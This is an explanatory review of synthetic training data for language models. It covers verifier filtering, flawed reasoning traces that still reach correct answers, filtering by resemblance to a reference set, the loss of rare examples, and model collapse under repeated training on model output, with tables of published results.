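*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to limited data and to a generator that produces inputs as well as labels. The generator estimates the mean and covariance of each class from a limited number of real examples, then draws new inputs from those estimates.

When wrong labels are the only flaw, the breakdown point stays the same but the change around it becomes gradual. The classifier's signal is the surplus of right over wrong labels passed per generated example, φ(1 − p) − ψp, which falls steadily to zero as p rises to p*. The paper's formula becomes simple when a strong penalty keeps the classifier's coefficients small. In an example with 100 features, where the best possible accuracy is 84.1%, a verifier that passes 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones puts p* at 73%.

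| Generated labels that are wrong | 100 examples generated | 1,000 generated | 100,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.6% | 81.9% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| 70% | 51.8% | 55.6% | 79.3% |
| 75% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 22.0% |

With 1,000 examples, a better verifier improves accuracy even when the error rate is well below the breakdown point, but with 100,000 it hardly matters until the error rate gets close to that point.

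Synthetic inputs that are distributed differently from real ones lower accuracy even if every label is right. When there are many features and few real examples, the generator estimates the covariance of the features poorly, and checking labels doesn't correct this. In tests on handwritten digits, synthetic images helped much more when the generator had estimated its statistics from a larger number of real images.

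El Firdoussi and colleagues also fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model to give safe answers, using 5,000 human examples and up to 35,000 synthetic ones, some with swapped labels. A verifier that passed 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones made the model steadily safer as synthetic data increased. A verifier that passed half of each, no better than chance, made the model less safe until the synthetic set was very large. Because the swaps were random, a verifier may do worse on a language model's own mistakes.

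### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Developers often train language models on worked solutions, or traces, and keep those whose final answer matches an answer key. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways in which a wrong solution can pass:

- The model checks a few cases and assumes that the pattern always holds.
- It makes a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|.
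- An invalid method happens to give the right number.
- The right answer appears suddenly, with no justification.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that made a mistake but reached the correct answer by coincidence. The task was to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A student who takes only one mathematics course must pick two of the three remaining courses. The model picked one, but there are three ways to pick either one or two courses from three, so it still reached the correct total of nine. The researchers read ten right-answer traces from each of two models and found serious flaws in four from one model and two from the other. Most of the wrong-answer traces they read had only minor errors.

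They then fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, on different kinds of solution to competition mathematics problems:

| Training solutions | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Generated, right final answer | 23% |
| Generated, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Right-answer set with 25% badly flawed solutions | 18% |
| Right-answer set with 50% badly flawed solutions | 14% |
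| Badly flawed solutions only | 8% |

The badly flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas, whereas an ordinary wrong-answer trace may be mostly sound. With 500 problems, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, and the figures are each model's best score during training. The results still suggest that an answer check treats a small slip and a nonsensical argument alike, although the nonsensical argument does much more harm. The human solutions may have done badly because their wording was less familiar to the model.

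The correctness of the final answer mattered far more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The same model scored 36% after training on traces with correct answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers.

Filtering does not always help even when wrong answers are available to remove. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They kept half of them by various rules and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set:

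| Answers kept | Number | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8 |
| Those without long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 |
| The shortest | 31,600 | 63.7 |
| Those entirely in English | 31,600 | 63.1 |
| Those that a GPT model judged correct | 31,600 | 61.4 |

The random half is the fair comparison for the filters because it is the same size. The judged set scored 3.4 points lower, about 2.4 standard errors. After so many comparisons, this is only moderate evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. In programming, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenCodeReasoning* that removing solutions that failed when run lowered benchmark accuracy, so they prioritised varied tasks over correct solutions.

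Filtering was crucial in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), which trained a model to judge each step of a solution. The filter used existing labels for individual steps to select generated critiques, so it checked the judgements the model had to learn, not just a final answer.

### Filtering by resemblance to good text

Articles and other open-ended texts have no single right answer to check. For these, developers often use classifier-based quality filtering:

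1. Collect a small reference set of text that they consider good.
2. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a classifier to distinguish the reference set from the large collection.
3. Score every document in the collection by how likely the classifier thinks it is to come from the reference set.
4. Keep the top-scoring fraction.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this on web text in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss on the reference text fell and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of these sets, models trained on the most strictly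 filtered text predicted the reference text worse than models trained on unfiltered web text.

This happens because the classifier's score depends on the ratio of a document type's share of the reference set to its share of the collection. Suppose the reference set is 60% articles and 40% questions with answers, and the web collection is 40% articles, 5% questions with answers and 55% junk. The ratio is 1.5 for articles and 8 for questions with answers.

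| Share of web text kept | Articles | Questions with answers | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| 45% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Keeping 45% of the examples removes the junk, but keeping only 5% also removes every article, even though articles make up most of the reference set. A model trained on that 5% would do well on a test made of questions and badly on articles.

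Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom one. The top groups were closest in content to ARC-Easy, which explains the higher benchmark scores.

Text filtered to resemble a reference set can be more useful for a benchmark than the reference set itself. The researchers took the top 20% of web text as a new, large reference set, then used it to select the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the new reference set. They always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so the results do not cover filtering so strict that too little text remains. They recommend using such filters to remove bad text, and warn against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

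The reference set also determines which good text the filter wrongly removes. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the set is unlikely to include every kind of good text. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), these filters may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

### Loss of hard and rare examples

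Even a perfect verifier makes a dataset easier, because generators fail more often on hard questions. Suppose 20% of questions are hard, and the generator is right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, so 20% of its answers are wrong overall. The table shows the result for a perfect verifier and for one that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Verifier | Hard questions in kept set | Wrong answers among kept easy ones | Wrong answers among kept hard ones |
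|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Perfect | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Imperfect | 14% | 3.6% | 33% |

The perfect verifier halves the share of hard questions. The imperfect verifier keeps more of them, but only because it accepts many wrong answers to them. Its error rate averages 7.7% but rises to one in three on hard questions, where the model most needs reliable examples.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) generalises the theories of Feng and El Firdoussi and adds a choice between easy and hard examples. It proves that, when data is plentiful and the verifier is excellent, the best subset of a fixed size contains the hard examples if the generator is also excellent, and the easy ones if the generator is poor. In the paper's simulations, keeping every example usually worked better than keeping only the hard ones or discarding at random, except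 when the generator was perfect and data was abundant.

They use this to explain conflicting results in mathematics. On a 2024 competition, training on 1,000 selected examples gave 56.7%, while training on the full set of 59,000 gave 53.3%. On the hardest questions from such competitions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. The explanation is plausible, but the first difference is one question out of 30, and the second comparison uses data from several sources.

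A team can measure what filtering removes by first sorting the examples into groups, for instance by topic, dialect or how often the generator gets a question right. It should then compare each group's share before and after filtering, and have people check some rejected examples from each group. To test whether the filter helps, the team can train one model on the filtered set and another on a random selection of unfiltered examples of the same size, then test both models on hard and rare cases separately.

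Setting a quota for each group prevents groups that are easy to generate from dominating the filtered data. Yi and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, keeping the 10% of generated images of each digit that their verifier rated most realistic. The verifier still tended to reject unusual versions of a digit, so a quota protects only the groups that a team has defined.

The team can also generate more answers to hard questions until enough pass. With a perfect verifier, a question that the generator gets right 40% of the time takes 2.5 attempts on average to get one right answer. But if the generator is right only 1% of the time and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 97% of the answers that pass are wrong, however many the team generates. Such questions need a stricter verifier or an answer written by a person.

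## Training repeatedly on model output

In most of the experiments so far, a generator produced data only once. When each model's output trains the next, errors can build up over many rounds. Even if the generator has no systematic fault, the output can lose variety because each model learns from a limited sample.

### How variety shrinks

Suppose the sizes of an estate agency's flats follow a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution). A simple generator estimates the mean and variance from 100 real flats and produces 100 new sizes. A second generator does the same using those 100 sizes, and each later generator uses only the sizes produced by the one before it.

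The points in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With n points, their average squared distance from the sample mean is expected to be 1 − 1/n times the true variance, so each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance is expected to remain after 100 rounds (0.99^100). With a million points per round, the expected loss after 100 rounds would be 0.01%.

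Most runs keep less variance than the average, because a minority of luckier runs raises the average. In the median run with n = 100, only about 13% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

A standard correction divides by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance, which keeps the expected variance constant. But random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original, and the median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with this correction the variance tends to zero with probability 1.

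The estimated mean also drifts. With the corrected variance, the expected squared drift after 100 rounds equals the original variance. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this drift, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected distance from the real distribution grow without limit.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose 1% of flats are in basements, and a generator copies the proportions in its training sample. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no basement flats, and if it contains none, no later model can produce one. After ten rounds, there is about an 84% chance that basement flats have disappeared. For a type that makes up 10% of flats, the chance is below 18%.

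Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a simple language model that learns how often each token follows a given context (the preceding words). One measure of variety is the chance that two tokens drawn for the same context differ. Each round of training on the previous round's output multiplies the expected value of this measure by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of training examples for that context. After ten rounds, about 35% of the variety remains with ten examples, and 99% with 1,000. If the rounds continue long enough, a single token survives in each context, and each token's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability.

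### Shumailov and colleagues' language models

In their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues also tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

The model then wrote the next 64 tokens for each 64-token block in the articles. These continuations formed a dataset as large as the original, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on it. They repeated this process for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

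Shumailov and colleagues reported that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept no real text. Schaeffer and colleagues read a chart in an earlier version of the paper as showing a smaller rise, with perplexity settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. By either account, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the real text each round and trained for ten passes instead of five, performance fell only slightly.

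Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. After a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods would overproduce common text even if the model had learned the real distribution perfectly.

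### Replacing data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the whole dataset in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the real data and all earlier output. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original.

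Replacing the data raised the test loss in every setting, while accumulating it left the loss the same or lowered it. The accumulating models trained on more text, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with sets of purely synthetic stories as large as the accumulated sets. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so dataset size does not fully explain the difference.

The results were less reassuring for images. When the researchers trained image generators called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

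For linear regression, the expected test error has an exact formula. With d coefficients, T examples per round, label noise of variance σ² and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the error after r rounds, in excess of the noise, is

- replacing: σ² × d/(T − d − 1) × r
- accumulating: σ² × d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In round r, the newest data make up only 1/r of the training set, so their random error shifts the estimate by 1/r as much and adds 1/r² as much to the squared error. The error therefore stays bounded, but the generated data never improve on the first model.

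Adding fresh real data can improve results. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025), each model trains only on a new batch of real data and the previous model's output. The table compares the error of these methods when estimating a mean, with the first model's error set to 1. Each new batch of real or generated data is the same size.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
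|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with the latest output | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Keep the first real batch and all output | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| New real batch plus latest output, pooled | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| New real batch plus latest output, best constant weight | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Keep every real batch, no output | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Only the last three methods use new real data in every round. The previous model's output helps in the third and fourth rows because it carries information from real batches that the team no longer has. If the team can keep those batches, training on them directly works much better.

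### How much new web text is machine-made

A developer who trains on web pages may use model output without intending to. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl through the detector Open Pangram. The detector found signs of AI authorship in 9.6% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, according to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The Next Web (2026) explains that the first figure is lower because most existing pages were published before the launch.

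Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a different figure from the company Graphite, which estimated that about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI. That share has been roughly flat since early 2025. Graphite's sample contained only articles and list-style pieces of at least 100 words, whereas Pew's covered web pages in general.

Detectors misjudge some pages, and Pew's figures also include text that AI substantially edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates a detector's false-positive rate by running it on pages from before ChatGPT. Suppose the detector flags 2% of those pages, nearly all by mistake, and catches 90% of AI-written pages. If it flags 10% of today's pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about (10 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 9%. The false-positive rate may have changed since, for instance if people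 now write more like chatbots.

The share of machine-made pages in a training set can also differ from the share on the web. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports Pew's figures of 9.3% for .com pages and about 1% for .edu and .gov pages, so the share in a training set depends on which sites it includes. Developers filter their data too, and people choose which model output to publish.

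By these figures, the web is closer to accumulation with fresh human text than to replacement, because old pages remain available in archives and about two thirds of new ones show no signs of AI authorship.

### What "model collapse" means

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They also judged which kinds of harm are likely for large models trained on web data:

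| What "collapse" means | Their forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
| Average error rises at all, compared with using only real data | None given |
| Average error grows without limit over the rounds | Unlikely |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Too slow to be a threat now |
| Error falls differently as the dataset grows | Possible |
| Whole groups of real cases disappear or blur together | Some loss expected |
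| Rare cases disappear | Some loss expected |
| The model produces things that never occur in the real data | None given |

The definition of collapse can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Some definitions of collapse also include the error floor that a fixed share of wrongly labelled data can cause in a single round.

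The average error can be a poor guide to what happens in a typical run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) examines repeated estimation of a variance from model output. The estimated variance shrinks to nearly zero in almost every run, but the average squared error grows without limit because the estimate becomes enormous in a few runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues think many people overstate the danger, since the most alarming results come from replacing all the data, which no leading developer does. They add that the largest developers already hold copies of the web from before it contained much machine-made text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the most pessimistic reading, describing collapse as generally irreversible and able to appear within a few rounds. Collapse is irreversible in a closed loop, which cannot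 recover a case it has lost, but a developer with archived real data can train a new model on that data.

The two sides also disagree about how fast collapse happens. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model, the number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. They conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. In Seddik and colleagues' analysis, however, the speed depends on the number of examples for each context, which may be small even in a huge dataset. Neither calculation applies directly to real language models, because they use what they learn from one context in others. Still, they could get worse at reproducing rare phrases and facts long before a problem appears in their average loss.

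The argument that accumulation prevents collapse has two weaknesses. Its guarantee covers average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has connected the other definitions to how data accumulate. It also assumes that each model trains on everything so far. With limited compute, a developer may train on a sample, in which the share of real data can keep falling. Experiments suggest that the loss then stabilises, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof. (Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent assessments.)

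The loss of rare cases is the most credible of these harms for a developer. Xie and Hu suggest watching for fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare subjects.

### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection is to keep the real data, label all generated examples and train on both. Filtering with a verifier can help if it brings in information that the generator lacks. When a company has to delete old records, for example for privacy reasons, He and colleagues offer a formula for combining new real data with the previous model's output. If k is the number of real examples per generated one, the best constant weight for the real data is

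w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

With equal amounts, w is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The weight matters more when there are many generated examples. These are the eventual errors in estimating a mean, relative to using only the latest real batch:

| Generated examples per real one | Best weight on real data | Error at best weight | Error with plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
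| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The formula assumes that the model can represent the real distribution exactly, so a generator with systematic faults should get less weight.

Another remedy is to generate more data in each round, which reduces the random error that the round adds. Xu and colleagues show that, without real data, linear growth is too slow to keep the average error bounded. If the dataset doubles every round, the error in estimating a mean never exceeds twice the first model's, but after 20 doublings the dataset is about a million times its original size. Growth must be even faster if the estimates are substantially biased.

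Shabgahi and colleagues changed the loss function instead. Language models tend to assign high probabilities to text they generated, so the new loss ignores any token the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Training then focuses more on less predictable tokens. If the threshold is too low, the variety of the model's output can grow uncontrollably instead of shrinking.

The researchers tested the new loss on two models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and they added a fixed amount of new human text. They report that with the new loss, a model can train on 2.3 times more synthetic data before it fails.

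That figure comes from a test of whether Llama preferred true statements about its training text to false ones. Shabgahi and colleagues counted accuracy below 75% as failure; chance was 50%. Accuracy on the part of the text the model had rewritten most often fell below 75% between the first and second rounds with the ordinary loss, and after three rounds with the new loss. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times, so its exact size is uncertain.

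Much of the benefit also seems unrelated to repeated training. On a mixture of encyclopedia text, everyday reasoning and mathematics, the new loss raised Llama's average score on four tests by about 2 points when all the training text was real, and by about 2.6 points after five rounds of added synthetic data.
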